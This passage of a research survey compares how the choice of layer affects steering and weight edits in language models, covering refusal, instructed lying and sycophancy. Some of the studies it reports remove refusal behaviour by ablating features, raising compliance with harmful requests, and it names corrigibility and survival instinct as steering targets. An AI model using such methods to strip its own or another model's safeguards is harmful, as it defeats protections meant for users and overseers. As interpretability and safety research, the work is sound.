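The agreement between reading and steering varied a great deal. For sex in Whisper, the rank correlation across layers between probe accuracy and the benefit of steering was 0.004 with difference-in-means vectors and −0.29 with probe-derived ones. For age in HuBERT, it was 0.64 with difference-in-means. The following table compares the peaks from all three studies, with depth as a percentage of the network:

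| Model | Input | What the probe reads | Best depth for reading | Best depth for steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 (1.7B, 4B, 8B, 14B) | Text | Progress in reasoning | 70%, 60%, 70%, 80% | 70%, 60%, 70%, 80% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | Text, audio, images | Emotion | 100% | 74% |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | Text, audio, images | Emotion | 81% | 48% |
| MiniCPM-o-4.5 | Text, audio, images | Emotion | 29% | 54% |
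| Whisper-medium | Speech | Speaker's sex | 38% | 96% |
| HuBERT-large | Speech | Speaker's age | 54% | 50% |

All the large gaps between the layer where probes are most accurate and the layer where steering works best come from speech or mixed-media models. In text models, probes can be accurate at layers where steering fails. This is evidence against choosing layers by probe accuracy, even if the best layer for probing is sometimes also the best for steering.

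The speech experiments are also a harder test than most steering work. In most steering work, the probe and the edit concern the same property, such as sincerity, but here the probe detects who is speaking and the edit has to improve the transcription. None of the 22 settings that Bourrel and colleagues selected for a second test reduced the share of wrong words by as much as 0.7 percentage points, and ranking layers by such small differences is probably very noisy.

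A change in a probe's output proves little about whether the model's behaviour has changed. In Wav2Vec2, an intervention at layer 4 raised the share of male speakers' clips that a probe at the next layer classified as female from 8.1% to 99.9%, but the word error rate only went from 36.76% to 36.88%. At the last layer, the probe classified 40.6% of the clips as female, compared with 39.7% without the intervention, so the later layers had undone nearly all of the change. In Whisper, the effect of a similar intervention lasted to the final layer, where the probe classified 96.5% of the clips as female, but the word error rate still fell by only 0.24 points.

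### Reading a layer with the model's own output matrix

Billa proposes replacing the trained probe with the matrix that the model itself uses to turn the final stream into logits. Applying that matrix to an earlier layer gives the next token that the model would predict if its remaining layers added nothing. Researchers call this technique the logit lens. For $N$ prompts with correct next tokens $t_i$, the score is the share for which the correct token comes first:

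$$A_{\text{lin}}(\ell) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\!\left[\arg\max_{u}\,\big(W_U\,\text{Norm}(h_\ell^{(i)})\big)_u = t_i\right]$$

$W_U$ is the output matrix, $\text{Norm}$ is the model's final normalisation, and the bracket equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 if not. For sequences in Gemma-2-2B, which has layers 0 to 25, $A_{\text{lin}}$ was zero up to layer 15, 0.60 at layer 20 and 0.71 at layer 24. A small trained network could already recover the right answer for 91% of prompts at layer 5, so the information was present long before it was in a form that the output matrix could use.

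The argument for the measure is that the output step is roughly additive. If $C(h)$ is the logits the output matrix produces from a stream $h$, then adding a vector $d$ gives about $C(h) + C(d)$, so steering with $d$ should raise the target answer if $C(d)$ favours it. This argument covers only the direct effect of $d$ on the output, and leaves out how later layers would process it.

To test the measure, Billa took a target answer in each of five kinds of task, such as "November" for sequences. The steering vector was the mean activation for prompts with that answer minus the mean for the rest. Its effect was the rise in the target's probability on the other prompts. These are the correlations with $A_{\text{lin}}$ across the 26 layers of Gemma-2-2B:

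| Task | Rank correlation | Partial correlation, controlling for layer number |
|---|---|---|
| Word transformations | 0.87 | 0.81 |
| Sequences | 0.81 | 0.87 |
| Arithmetic | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Analogies | 0.87 | 0.65 |
| Geography | 0.76 | 0.37 |
| All five together | 0.78 | 0.51 |

The partial correlation matters because both quantities rise towards the output, so any measure that increases with depth would correlate fairly well with steering. A value of 0.51 suggests that $A_{\text{lin}}$ adds some information beyond depth, but the control removes only a linear trend, whereas $A_{\text{lin}}$ stays at zero for more than half the network and then climbs sharply. If steering follows the same pattern for an unrelated reason, the correlation will remain after the control. The vectors for analogies and word transformations also come from only three and four prompts with the target answer, respectively.

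Choosing the layer where $A_{\text{lin}}$ peaked gave the best layer, or one almost as good, for four of the five tasks. On geography, it peaked at the last layer, where steering achieved only 0.1% of the possible effect. Excluding the last layer fixes this. But always steering at the second-to-last layer, which requires no measurement, achieved between 79% and 100% of the best effect on all five tasks, so most of the benefit on this model came from steering at a late layer.

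Steering at the middle layer, the usual choice, worked poorly. At layer 13 of Gemma-2-2B, it had no effect on four tasks and raised the target's probability by only 0.006 on arithmetic. Billa also tried to make models answer "Paris" when the right answer was "London". Steering at layer 13 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 8 of the 16-layer OLMo-2-1B-Instruct, where $A_{\text{lin}}$ was zero, did not change the completions. Steering at layer 22 of Gemma and layer 13 of OLMo produced completions that gave Big Ben's location as Paris.

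$A_{\text{lin}}$ may be more useful for predicting which concepts one can steer at all. In five models, its peak value had a rank correlation of 0.86 to 0.91 with the largest steering effect across 23 or 24 pairs of opposing answers, such as "Europe" and "Asia". Part of this correlation is trivial, because concepts that the output matrix can't decode at any layer also have almost no steering effect. Among concepts with a peak above 0.1, the correlation was 0.50 and 0.52 in two of the smaller models and 0.84 to 0.93 in the other three.

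The method requires a single correct token, which behaviours such as refusal and sycophancy don't have. For refusal, Billa instead used separation along the steering vector, so the refusal result supports a score like $d'$ more than it supports $A_{\text{lin}}$.

### Information already encoded and layers still to come

Wang and colleagues explain the best steering layer as a compromise between two factors. The layer must already encode the emotion, and enough layers must remain to act on the push. With $p(\ell)$ for probe accuracy and $L$ for the number of the last layer, they propose

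$$\text{effect}(\ell) \propto \max(0,\; p(\ell) - \theta) \times \max(0,\; L - \ell - \tau)$$

The thresholds $\theta$ and $\tau$ set the minimum accuracy and the minimum number of remaining layers. Suppose $L$ is 27, $\theta$ is 0.54, $\tau$ is 0, and accuracy is 0.50 at layer 10, 0.60 at layer 20 and 0.64 at layer 27. Layer 10 scores zero because its accuracy is below the threshold, and layer 27 scores zero because no layers come after it. Layer 20 scores (0.60 − 0.54) × (27 − 20) = 0.42, the highest of the three.

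They fitted the two thresholds separately for each model:

| Model | $\theta$ | $\tau$ | Predicted best layer | Measured best layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 0.54 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 0.24 | 14 | 16 | 15 |
| MiniCPM-o-4.5 | 0.24 | 0 | 10 | 19 |

The first two matches are weak evidence, because two thresholds were adjusted to fit one peak. The failure on MiniCPM is more informative, because no choice of thresholds could have avoided it. After the layer where the probe is most accurate, accuracy is no higher and fewer layers remain, so the predicted effect can only fall. The formula therefore can't place the steering peak after the reading peak, but in MiniCPM the steering peak comes nine layers later. Wang and colleagues suggest a third factor, a minimum depth for steering to work that differs between models, but they have no independent way to measure it.

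MiniCPM's steering peak may be unreliable. Steering the model towards joy at layers 14, 18, 22 and 27 raised the probability of joy by only 0.022, with a confidence interval that includes zero. If steering hardly works in a model, which layer appears best could be largely due to noise.

In the layer sweep by Panickssery and colleagues, steering worked best before the halfway point of the network in both sizes of Llama 2. Text models therefore don't all fit Wang and colleagues' further conclusion that the best steering layer always falls between about half and three quarters of the way through.

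The two-factor account and $A_{\text{lin}}$ can recommend different layers. In Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, the word for the target emotion typically entered the logit lens's top 50 candidates only at layer 23. At layers 18 to 20, where steering worked best, it ranked around ten-thousandth, so $A_{\text{lin}}$ would be near zero there and favour a later layer. On the Gemma-2-2B tasks, probes were more than 93% accurate from the first layer onwards, so unless $\theta$ is very close to the maximum accuracy, the two-factor formula favours early layers, where steering had no effect.

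Much of this conflict probably arises because the two studies measured different outcomes. Billa measured the probability of one next token, which steering at a late layer can raise directly. Wang and colleagues measured the emotional tone of up to 80 tokens, which depends more on processing in later layers. Sweeping the layers of one text model for both outcomes, with the same vectors and relative strengths, would show whether the best layer is earlier when the target is a whole passage.

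## Refusal compared with other behaviours

Arditi and colleagues developed their selection rule on refusal, and COSMIC and Selective Steering also use refusal as their main test. One reason is that people mostly agree on which requests are harmful and which are harmless, so an experimenter can collect two clearly contrasting sets. Refusal is also easy to score. In *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (Kompella and Mahajan, 2026), a keyword check and a language model agreed on whether an answer was a refusal for 38 of 39 sampled answers.

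Other behaviours take more work to score than refusal. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Resisting Harmful Instructions through Training-Free Weight Editing*, wanted models to answer honestly even when told to lie. To recognise a lie, they first had to record the model's answer to the same question asked plainly. They also had to rule out edits that only made the model answer "false" more often, which would look like honesty on false statements and dishonesty on true ones. For sycophancy, Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Devil's Advocate*, asked every question twice with the options in opposite orders, because Gemma 2 27B had a 93% bias towards option A.

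Some parts of a rule for choosing which layers to edit for refusal can't be reused unchanged for other behaviours. The refusal metric relies on a few fixed opening words, which honest and sycophantic answers don't have. The layer chosen for refusal might still work for other behaviours, which would avoid a new search for each one.

### Refusal by depth in a mixture-of-experts model

Sarvam-30B is an open reasoning model for English and the major Indian languages. It has 19 layers, numbered 0 to 18. In every layer except the first, the feed-forward part consists of 128 smaller networks called experts, and each token goes through only a few of them. Kompella and Mahajan wanted to know why models of this kind often refuse a harmful request in English but answer it in another language.

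Two difference-in-means vectors were computed at each layer. The harm vector points from harmless prompts to matched harmful ones, measured at the input. The refusal vector points from compliant answers to refusals, measured where the model gives its verdict. The two vectors are nearly perpendicular at every layer, with an absolute cosine similarity of at most 0.10.

Next, they took harmful requests that the model had answered in the Indian languages and added the harm vector at one layer, at every step of generation:

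| Layer | 5 | 8 | 10 | 12 | 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth | 26% | 42% | 53% | 63% | 74% |
| Requests now refused | 87% | 93% | 80% | 47% | 29% |

Depth here is the layer number divided by the number of layers. The drop after layer 10 is large, but the order of the first three layers tested is uncertain. In a separate test at layer 10 with the same multiplier, the model refused 65% of the requests (confidence interval 50% to 78%), compared with 80% in the sweep. It refused only 4% of the harmless requests in that separate test. The sweep has no figure for harmless requests at layers 5 and 8, so the pushes there may have caused more needless refusals.

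Steering strength may also explain part of the drop. Kompella and Mahajan used one multiplier throughout, and at layer 10 the steering vector's norm was about 27% of the residual stream's. If the residual stream's norm grows with depth, as it does in Qwen2.5-7B, the steering vector was smaller relative to the stream at layer 14.

The refusal vector separated refused answers cleanly from the rest, yet adding it produced a refusal in at most one of five trials. Five trials are very few, but an experimenter relying on separation scores would have favoured this vector. The distance between the means of refused and complied answers was 2.2 at layer 4, 13.7 at layer 11 and 81.7 at layer 18, so ranking by raw distance selects the last layer, far from the best steering layer. When measured along the harm vector and divided by the spread, as in $d'$, the separation peaked at layer 9, next to the best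 steering layer. The peak was only 0.95, so this is another case where a low peak still marked a good layer.

Measuring the effect on a single token would also have been misleading. When Kompella and Mahajan added the harm vector at layer 10 for a single pass, the log-probability of a refusal token rose by 1.70 at that layer, according to the logit lens. The increase shrank to 0.62 by layer 14, and at the output the log-probability was 1.31 lower than without steering. The vector caused refusals only when they added it again for each new token. Sarvam-30B writes out its reasoning before it answers, which may be why the effect has to build up over multiple tokens. Arditi and colleagues' rule scores the first token of the reply, so it may not suit reasoning models.

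A different edit worked at layer 18. Gradient-based attribution indicated that the experts in that layer push towards refusal and its attention pushes against it by a similar amount. Halving the attention output there made the model refuse 54% of the harmful requests it had previously answered. Doubling the experts' output instead produced refusals in three of six cases, but degraded the text. In this one model, adding the harm vector therefore restored refusal best at a depth of around 26–53%, while weakening attention worked at 95%.

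### Two kinds of refusal in Gemma-2-9B

Models refuse for different reasons, and the best layer to edit could depend on the reason. In *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, Khindkar and Povarova (2026) compared refusals of harmful requests with refusals to reveal the system prompt or other internal rules. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents activations as many features, only a few of which are active at once. For each kind of refusal, they switched off the 250 features most associated with it, at layer 9, 20 or 31 of the 42 layers in Gemma-2-9B-IT.

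A language model rated how far each answer complied, from 0 to 5, and classified it as a formal refusal, a deflection or neither. The table shows how much each measure changed on the kind of prompt that the edit targeted:

| Refusal targeted and measure | Layer 9 | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests, rise in compliance | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| Harmful requests, fall in formal refusals (points) | 5 | 30 | 25 |
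| Questions about itself, rise in compliance | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Questions about itself, fall in formal refusals (points) | 15 | 25 | 15 |

For harmful requests, editing layer 20 had the larger effect on both measures, and editing layer 9 had almost none. For questions about the model itself, the effect on compliance was larger at layer 9, while the effect on formal refusals was larger at layer 20. There were only 20 prompts of each kind, so 15 and 25 points correspond to three and five prompts. The confidence interval for the compliance effect at layer 20 also includes zero. Khindkar and Povarova conclude that the two kinds of refusal have separate mechanisms with different layer profiles. The results support this for layer 9, where one edit had an effect and the other apparently didn't, but they don't establish a best layer for refusals about the model itself.

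Another disadvantage of layer 31 is that switching off the harm features there raised compliance with questions about the model by 0.65, compared with 0.05 at layer 20. This may be because the top harm features at layer 31 concerned apologies and warnings, which many kinds of refusal share, whereas those at layer 9 concerned content such as step-by-step guides and chemical reactions. Layer 20 is therefore a better choice than layer 31 for changing one kind of refusal while leaving the others alone.

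Khindkar and Povarova also added the harm vector while the model was refusing to describe its instructions. With the vector added at layer 20, the model still refused but cited danger and illegality as its reasons. Words related to danger and illegality rose from 2.55 to 10.37 per 100 tokens, compared with 1.13 to 2.16 for random vectors of the same length. At layers 25, 28 and 31, the text became incoherent at lower strengths.

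In the smaller Gemma-2-2B-IT, the same edit worked best at layer 12 of 26, or 46% of the depth, close to the 48% for layer 20 in the larger model. This similarity may not mean that the best relative depth transfers between models, because layers 12 and 20 were the earliest ones tried in each model for this edit, and the true peaks could be earlier and further apart. The ranking of layers in the smaller model also depended on the edit's strength. At a multiplier of 0.5, the rate was 4.29 at layer 16 and 2.79 at layer 12. At 1.0, the order reversed, with 2.32 at layer 16 and 6.37 at layer 12.

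### Orders to lie

Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues edit weights in every layer, then test which layers mattered. They run 25 questions through the model twice, once with an instruction to answer falsely and once with an instruction to answer truthfully. For each input channel of a weight matrix, they measure its average activity under both instructions, $\bar n^F$ and $\bar n^T$. A weight's score is

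$$s_{ij} = |W_{ij}|\,\big(v\,\bar n_j^F - (1-v)\,\bar n_j^T\big)$$

with $v = 0.27$, so a channel scores above zero only if it is at least 2.7 times as active under the instruction to lie. They then shrink, delete or reverse the 4% of weights in each matrix with the highest scores. Averaged over five models, honest answers to system prompts that order a lie rose from 63.0% to 84.9%. Steering at a single layer reached 78.7%.

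To find where the edit acts, the edit was restricted to a range of layers, with the selected weights and strength unchanged. In Llama-3.1-8B, Phi-4-mini and Qwen2.5-7B, which have 28 to 32 layers, editing the first 13 to 16 layers was enough for 95% of the full gain. Reaching the same level from the output end required editing the last 19 to 31 layers. Editing a single layer near the middle gave 46% of the gain in Llama (layer 13) and 39% in Phi (layer 12).

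Late edits could work against the early ones. In Phi, editing only the first 26 layers gave 123% of the honesty gain from editing all 32 (confidence interval 111% to 139%), so including the last six made the model less honest. However, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues tuned the strength for the edit as a whole, and a late range on its own might do better with a strength chosen for it.

The distribution of the selected weights across layers did not reliably predict these results. In Llama and Phi, the weights with positive scores clustered at the layers with the largest single-layer effects. In Falcon3-3B, OLMo-2 and Qwen2.5-7B, they were spread through the network or skewed towards the output, yet the effect still came from the first half. Choosing the layers with the most high-scoring weights would have failed in those three models.

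A likely reason for the early effect is that the edit changes how the model processes the instruction. When Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues selected weights by their activity on the answer tokens instead, they got at most a fifth of the gain, presumably because whether the model will obey is already determined by the time it writes its answer. The profile is for obeying an order to state something false, and other forms of dishonesty may have a different one. The edit had no effect when a prompt gave the model an incentive to lie without ordering it to, and selecting weights with instructions to write fiction or make an honest mistake reduced lying more than selecting them with explicit orders to lie.

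A related method, CreativityNeuro, edits weights to make a model's ideas more varied, and its effect comes from the later layers. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues attribute the contrast mainly to the task, since variety depends on choosing among many acceptable continuations, and the layers near the output influence that choice most directly. The two methods also select weights differently, and no one has run both selection rules on both tasks. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that the best layers to edit are in the first half or the middle for every behaviour.

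The steering baseline in the same work shows how much the choice of layer can depend on the test. For each model and benchmark, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues tried layers at about a quarter, a half and three quarters of the depth, with several strengths. Of the combinations that passed their checks, they kept the one that gave the most honest answers. In Qwen2.5-3B, they chose layer 27 of 36 for one benchmark of instructed lying and layer 9 for the other, although the vectors came from the same prompts. The strengths also differed, at 18% of the typical stream length for layer 27 and 50% for layer 9, so the two combinations may have worked about equally well.

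### Sycophancy

Sycophancy is harder to treat as one behaviour than refusal. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) separates agreeing with a user who is wrong, agreeing with a user who is right, and praising the user. It finds that steering can change each one while leaving the others fairly stable, but only at some layers. A layer counts as selective if steering there moves the target behaviour by at least 3 percentage points and by at least three times as much as it moves the others. A layer where steering changes agreement with incorrect users by 20 points and agreement with correct users by 10 would therefore fail, despite the large effect. The number of selective layers and the strength of steering at them vary with the model and the behaviour.

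This rule guards against selecting a layer where steering makes the model disagree with everything. Such a layer would score very well in a plain sweep if the test contained only false opinions. Selection rules for refusal have a similar safeguard, the KL condition on harmless requests, but for sycophancy the experimenter has to include users with correct opinions in the test set.

Most other work on sycophancy treats it as a single direction and chooses the layer in quite different ways:

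- *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) adds the largest shift towards sycophancy that steering achieves at a layer to the largest shift away from it, and takes the layer with the highest total. This gave layer 15 in SmolLM3-3B, 13 in OLMo-3-7B-Instruct and 12 in Llama-3.1-Tülu-3-8B.
- Hundia and colleagues took the layer with the most sycophantic answers in a sweep. In Llama-3.1-8B this was layer 20, although the best layers for their other four behaviours fell between 11 and 18.
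- Kelkar and colleagues steered at layer 22 of 46 in Gemma 2 27B and layer 32 of 64 in Qwen 3 32B, which are the standard layers of a published library of vectors. They did not test any others.
- O'Brien, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Bad Neurons*, fine-tuned about 3% of the feed-forward neurons in two Gemma-2 models. They chose the layers by how widely activations differed between sycophantic and other answers, then by which combination gave the most accurate probe.

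*Don't Blame The Preferences* also reports that the strongest responses to steering were around layer 20, later than any layer it selects. Both positive and negative pushes there seemed to shift the measure strongly in the negative direction. Such a layer is sensitive to steering but gives little control, because reversing the vector doesn't reverse the effect. An experimenter who tried only the negative push would consider the layer a success, and would need to test both directions to find the problem.

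Kelkar and colleagues' comparison with random vectors shows the same difficulty. In Qwen 3 32B, their sycophancy vector lowered the log-odds of the sycophantic answer by 1.97, but ten random vectors of the same length lowered it by 1.10 on average. More than half of the effect could therefore come from disturbing the model at layer 32. In Gemma 2 27B, the figures were 0.88 and 0.22, which is better evidence that the direction matters. Neither result shows that the middle layer is the best one. Kelkar and colleagues also found that vectors for critical roles, such as a sceptic, reduced sycophancy at the same layers despite being nearly perpendicular to the sycophancy vector.

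O'Brien and colleagues chose nine layers between layers 5 and 24 in the 26-layer 2B model, and eleven between layers 5 and 33 in the 42-layer 9B model. This doesn't match their description of the search, which covered the last 30% of the layers. After fine-tuning, the 2B model gave the sycophantic answer to 50% of the questions about language research and philosophy, down from about 90%, but its rate on political questions rose from 50% to 80%. A model that always chose the first of two options would also score 50% if the sycophantic answer came first half the time. They tried no other set of layers, so the results can't show whether probe accuracy was a good way to choose them.

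There may also be no good layer for some forms of sycophancy. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) found no usable direction for giving in to user pushback in either model. It also cites earlier work in which sycophancy was easy to read from the residual stream, but steering succeeded only in a few attention heads in the middle layers. For a behaviour like that, a better way of ranking layers won't help, because a whole layer is too large a unit to edit.

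### One method applied to several behaviours

*How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) comes closest to a direct test of whether a layer found on refusal suits other behaviours. It applies contrastive activation addition, the method of Panickssery and colleagues, to seven behaviours in four models. For each one, it compares the behaviour at strengths of +1 and −1 at every layer, then searches more finely over the layers and strengths near the best region. These are the final layers for four of the behaviours, in three models with 32 layers and one with 28:

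| Behaviour | 32 layers | 32 layers | 32 layers | 28 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 13 | 13 | 13 | 18 |
| Hallucination | 13 | 13 | 13 | 18 |
| Corrigibility | 13 | 14 | 13 | 18 |
| Sycophancy | 12 | 16 | 13 | 18 |

The same layer was chosen for refusal and the other behaviour in 9 of 12 cases. The chosen layers were one apart in two cases and three apart in the last, sycophancy in the second model. This agrees with the shared peak that Panickssery and colleagues found in Llama 2. With this kind of vector, an experimenter who has found a good layer for refusal in a model can reasonably start there for another behaviour.

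The shared peak may come more from the model than from the behaviours. If later layers respond especially strongly to changes at layer 13, nearly any vector that carries some information about the answer would work best there. The account of sensitivity in *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* would predict this. The weight edit against lying also had large single-layer effects at layers 12 and 13 of two 32-layer models, even though it uses no steering vector.

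Sycophancy in Llama-3.1-8B is an exception, since Hundia and colleagues found that steering worked best at layer 20. But steering hardly increased sycophancy in that model at any layer, so layer 20 could easily have come out best by chance.

### Transfer between models

Layers transfer less well between models than between behaviours within a model. In *How Far Can You Steer?*, the depth for refusal is 41% in the three 32-layer models and 64% in the 28-layer one, a bigger gap than between any two behaviours in the same model. Arditi and colleagues' rule also chose widely different depths for refusal, even in models of similar size.

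Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) provide the broadest evidence in *Steering off Course*. They tested up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, on simple tasks such as giving a word's antonym, a country's capital or a translation. One method used a task vector, which is the residual stream at one layer after the model has read five worked examples. They substituted this vector for the stream at the same layer when the model saw a new word with no examples, and measured how much of the five-example accuracy it recovered. They also tested function vectors, which add up the average outputs of selected attention heads.

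For each combination of model and task, they searched every layer and kept the best:

| Method | Reached half of the five-example accuracy | Reached 90% of it |
|---|---|---|
| Function vector, default settings | 47% | 20% |
| Function vector, tuned strength and number of heads | 76% | 52% |
| Task vector | 69% | 35% |

The best layer varied widely with the model and the task. Task vectors often had high accuracy at the best layer but low average accuracy across layers, so using another model's layer would be risky. In 31% of the model and task combinations, no layer brought a task vector to even half of the accuracy reached with examples. These failures are convincing because the search took the maximum over all layers, which tends to overstate the method's accuracy. Task vectors worked better in large models, and reasonably well in all seven with at least 13 billion parameters.

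Da Silva and colleagues looked for an explanation in the number of layers and attention heads, the vocabulary and other design features, but found no pattern. An experimenter therefore can't tell from a model's description whether a layer chosen for another model will suit it. On average, function vectors worked better after instruction tuning and task vectors worked worse, so even a layer found on the base version of a model needs checking on the chat version.

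They also tested DoLa, a layer-selection rule meant to make answers more factual, which was developed on a single model family, the first Llama models. For every token, DoLa uses the logit lens to find the earlier layer whose predictions differ most from the final ones, then favours words whose probability has risen since that layer. It raised accuracy on TruthfulQA in the first Llama models, from 26% to 32% in the 7B model. Among the other nine models, accuracy rose in one, stayed the same in five and fell in three, including Qwen 2 72B, where it went from 44% to 39%. DoLa relies on facts emerging gradually over the layers, but in several models the correct and incorrect answers both stayed improbable until the same late layer and then rose together, so comparing with an earlier layer helped little.

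Refusal in mixture-of-experts models also has a similar general arrangement across models, though the details differ. Kompella and Mahajan repeated their attribution on Qwen3-30B-A3B. Experts near the output again pushed towards refusal and attention pushed against it, but the attention was at layer 40 and the experts at layer 47, whereas in Sarvam-30B both were in the last layer. Strengthening the experts raised refusals by at most 24 percentage points before the text became incoherent.

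### Best depths side by side

The next table brings together the main results on refusal, lying and sycophancy, including two from earlier work on Llama models:

| Behaviour | Model | Kind of edit | Best depth | How the layer was chosen | Work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Llama 3 8B | Ablation at all layers | 38% (extraction) | Lowest bypass score, with conditions | Arditi and colleagues |
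| Refusal | Sarvam-30B | Adding a harm vector | 42% | Best of five reported layers | Kompella and Mahajan |
| Refusal | Sarvam-30B | Halving attention output | 95% | Attribution | Kompella and Mahajan |
| Refusal, harmful requests | Gemma-2-9B | Switching off features | 48% | Best of three layers | Khindkar and Povarova |
| Refusal, questions about itself | Gemma-2-9B | Switching off features | 21% or 48% | Best of three layers, on two measures | Khindkar and Povarova |
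| Refusal | Four models | Adding a vector | 41%, 41%, 41%, 64% | Full sweep, then finer search | *How Far Can You Steer?* |
| Instructed lying | Llama-3.1-8B, Phi-4-mini, Qwen2.5-7B | Weight edit | About the first half | Fewest early layers with 95% of the gain | Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues |
| Instructed lying | Qwen2.5-3B | Adding a vector | 75% or 25% | Best of three depths, on two benchmarks | Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues |
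| Sycophancy | Four models | Adding a vector | 38%, 50%, 41%, 64% | Full sweep, then finer search | *How Far Can You Steer?* |
| Sycophancy | Llama-3.1-8B | Adding a vector | 19–31% | Best block of five layers | Bajwa and Poesio |
| Sycophancy | Llama-3.1-8B | Adding a vector | 63% | Sweep of layers 10–31 | Hundia and colleagues |
| Sycophancy | Llama-3.1-Tülu-3-8B | Adding a vector | 38% | Largest total shift in both directions | *Don't Blame The Preferences* |
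| Sycophancy | Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B | Adding a vector | 48%, 50% (not tested) | Standard layers of a library | Kelkar and colleagues |
| Sycophancy | Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B | Fine-tuning neurons | 19–92%, 12–79% | Activation spread and probe accuracy | O'Brien and colleagues |

This table doesn't establish a typical depth for each behaviour. The three results for sycophancy in Llama-3.1-8B and its Tülu version range from layer 6 to layer 20, although the models share an architecture. Bajwa and Poesio scored the model's judgement of somebody else's transcript, Hundia and colleagues scored multiple-choice answers, and *Don't Blame The Preferences* counted shifts in both directions. Their vectors also came from different examples, and sycophancy may mean flattery in one set and giving up a correct answer in another.

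The method of setting steering strength can also change which layer appears most effective. Some of these searches used one multiplier at every layer, some tuned it for each layer, and Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues scaled their steering vectors to the typical length of the residual stream.

The best layer a study reports also depends on which layers it tested. Hundia and colleagues started at layer 10, so they could not have found a peak at layers 6 to 10, where Bajwa and Poesio found theirs. A best depth of 48% in Gemma-2-9B means only that layer 20 did better than layers 9 and 31. The rows for ablation and for switching off features also measure something different from the rows for adding a vector, since removing something works only where the model has written it.

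Comparisons within a single study avoid most of these problems, and they support reusing the refusal layer for other behaviours when the model, the kind of vector and the scoring all stay the same. Testing that layer and its neighbours on the new behaviour takes a small fraction of the work of a full sweep. For sycophancy, it would be worth also testing a few layers further away, because published choices differ most for this behaviour.

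## What the choice of layer costs in general capability

Researchers have mostly identified the best depths for editing refusal, lying and sycophancy by ranking layers by how much an edit changes the behaviour. A layer can rank first because later layers respond strongly to any change made there. An edit at that layer may then also do more damage to everything else the model does. To choose well, an experimenter needs to know how much an edit at each layer changes the behaviour for the same loss of capability.

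### How an edit does damage

An edit can produce activations that no text would. Later layers learned during training to process only the activations that text produces, so the model's output may be poor. In *Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering*, Kortukov, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) suggest that this is probably why strong steering raised the perplexity of their models' output. They cite earlier evidence that steering can produce activations that no prompt can.

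An edit can also change the model's activations on ordinary text because its direction overlaps with a component that all texts share. Dang and Ngo (2026), in *Centered Ablation*, analyse this for directional ablation at the last layer, where activations cluster far from zero around one common direction. Suppose that activations on ordinary text lie near (0, 10) and the experimenter ablates the direction (0.6, 0.8). The component along that direction is 8, so the edit turns (0, 10) into (−4.8, 3.6), even though the text is unrelated to the behaviour. Ablating (1, 0), which is perpendicular to the shared component, would leave (0, 10) unchanged.

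At the last layer, the edit effectively adds a fixed pattern to the next-token scores. The cosine between the activation and the direction determines how much of the pattern it adds. Once this addition exceeds the normal spread of the scores, the same few tokens score highest at every step and the text becomes repetitive. Gemma-2-9B's output became repetitive in this way on half of the test prompts, but on only 1% after Dang and Ngo removed the overlap from the direction. Lowering the edit's strength is a poor substitute because it weakens the effects on the target behaviour and on ordinary text by the same factor.

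The derivation covers only the last layer, where no later layer can respond to the edit. Overlap presumably does harm at earlier layers too, and an experimenter could compute the overlap at every layer from existing recordings. But Dang and Ngo did not test whether overlap predicts the damage from edits in the middle of a network.

Adding a vector, by contrast, applies the same shift to the activation of every token, including those that already show the desired behaviour and those for which the behaviour is irrelevant.

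### Behaviour–capability frontiers

In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Deepanshu Raj measured how strongly one can steer a model before its loss of capability passes a fixed limit. Raj tested Llama 2 7B Chat, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, Mistral 7B Instruct and Qwen2.5 7B Instruct on seven behaviours: sycophancy, refusal, hallucination, corrigibility, survival instinct, a preference for immediate rewards, and coordination with other AI systems. To choose a layer, Raj first compared the average probability of the matching answer at strengths of −1 and 1 in every layer. Raj then took the nine layers centred on the best one and tried strengths from −2 to 2 in steps of 0.5 at each. The chosen layer had the highest sum of the largest gain towards the behaviour and the largest gain away from it.

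Capability only came in after this. At the chosen layer, Raj measured how each strength changed accuracy on MMLU, ARC-Challenge (science questions) and HellaSwag (choosing the plausible continuation of a description). With $L_k(\alpha)$ for the lower confidence bound on the change in test $k$, a strength $\alpha$ is acceptable under a budget $\varepsilon$ if

$$\min_k L_k(\alpha) \ge -\varepsilon$$

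The final setting is the acceptable strength that changes the behaviour most, or zero if no acceptable strength helps. Repeating this for budgets of 1, 3 and 5 percentage points gives a behaviour–capability frontier, showing the largest behaviour change available within each budget.

Raj then froze each setting and tested it on new questions. To pass, it had to move the behaviour by an amount clearly above zero and keep all three capability tests within the budget. Four models, seven behaviours and two steering directions make 56 cases for each budget:

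| Budget | Cases with a non-zero strength | Cases that passed on new questions | Share that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 | 9 | 38% |
| 3 points | 55 | 40 | 73% |
| 5 points | 56 | 43 | 77% |

The behaviour changes were nearly as large on the new questions, averaging 12.4 points, as on the questions used for selection, where they averaged 12.5. With the 1-point limit on capability loss, 23 of the 24 settings still changed the behaviour, but only 9 stayed within the limit.

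Part of that failure rate is statistical. Suppose steering changes the outcome on 8% of 1,500 questions, half from right to wrong and half from wrong to right. The average loss is zero, but the 95% confidence interval extends to a loss of about 1.4 points, so a harmless edit would fail a 1-point budget. Choosing among several strengths also favours those that scored well by chance on the first set of questions. Raj therefore warns that the low pass rate at 1 point may not be due to real damage alone.

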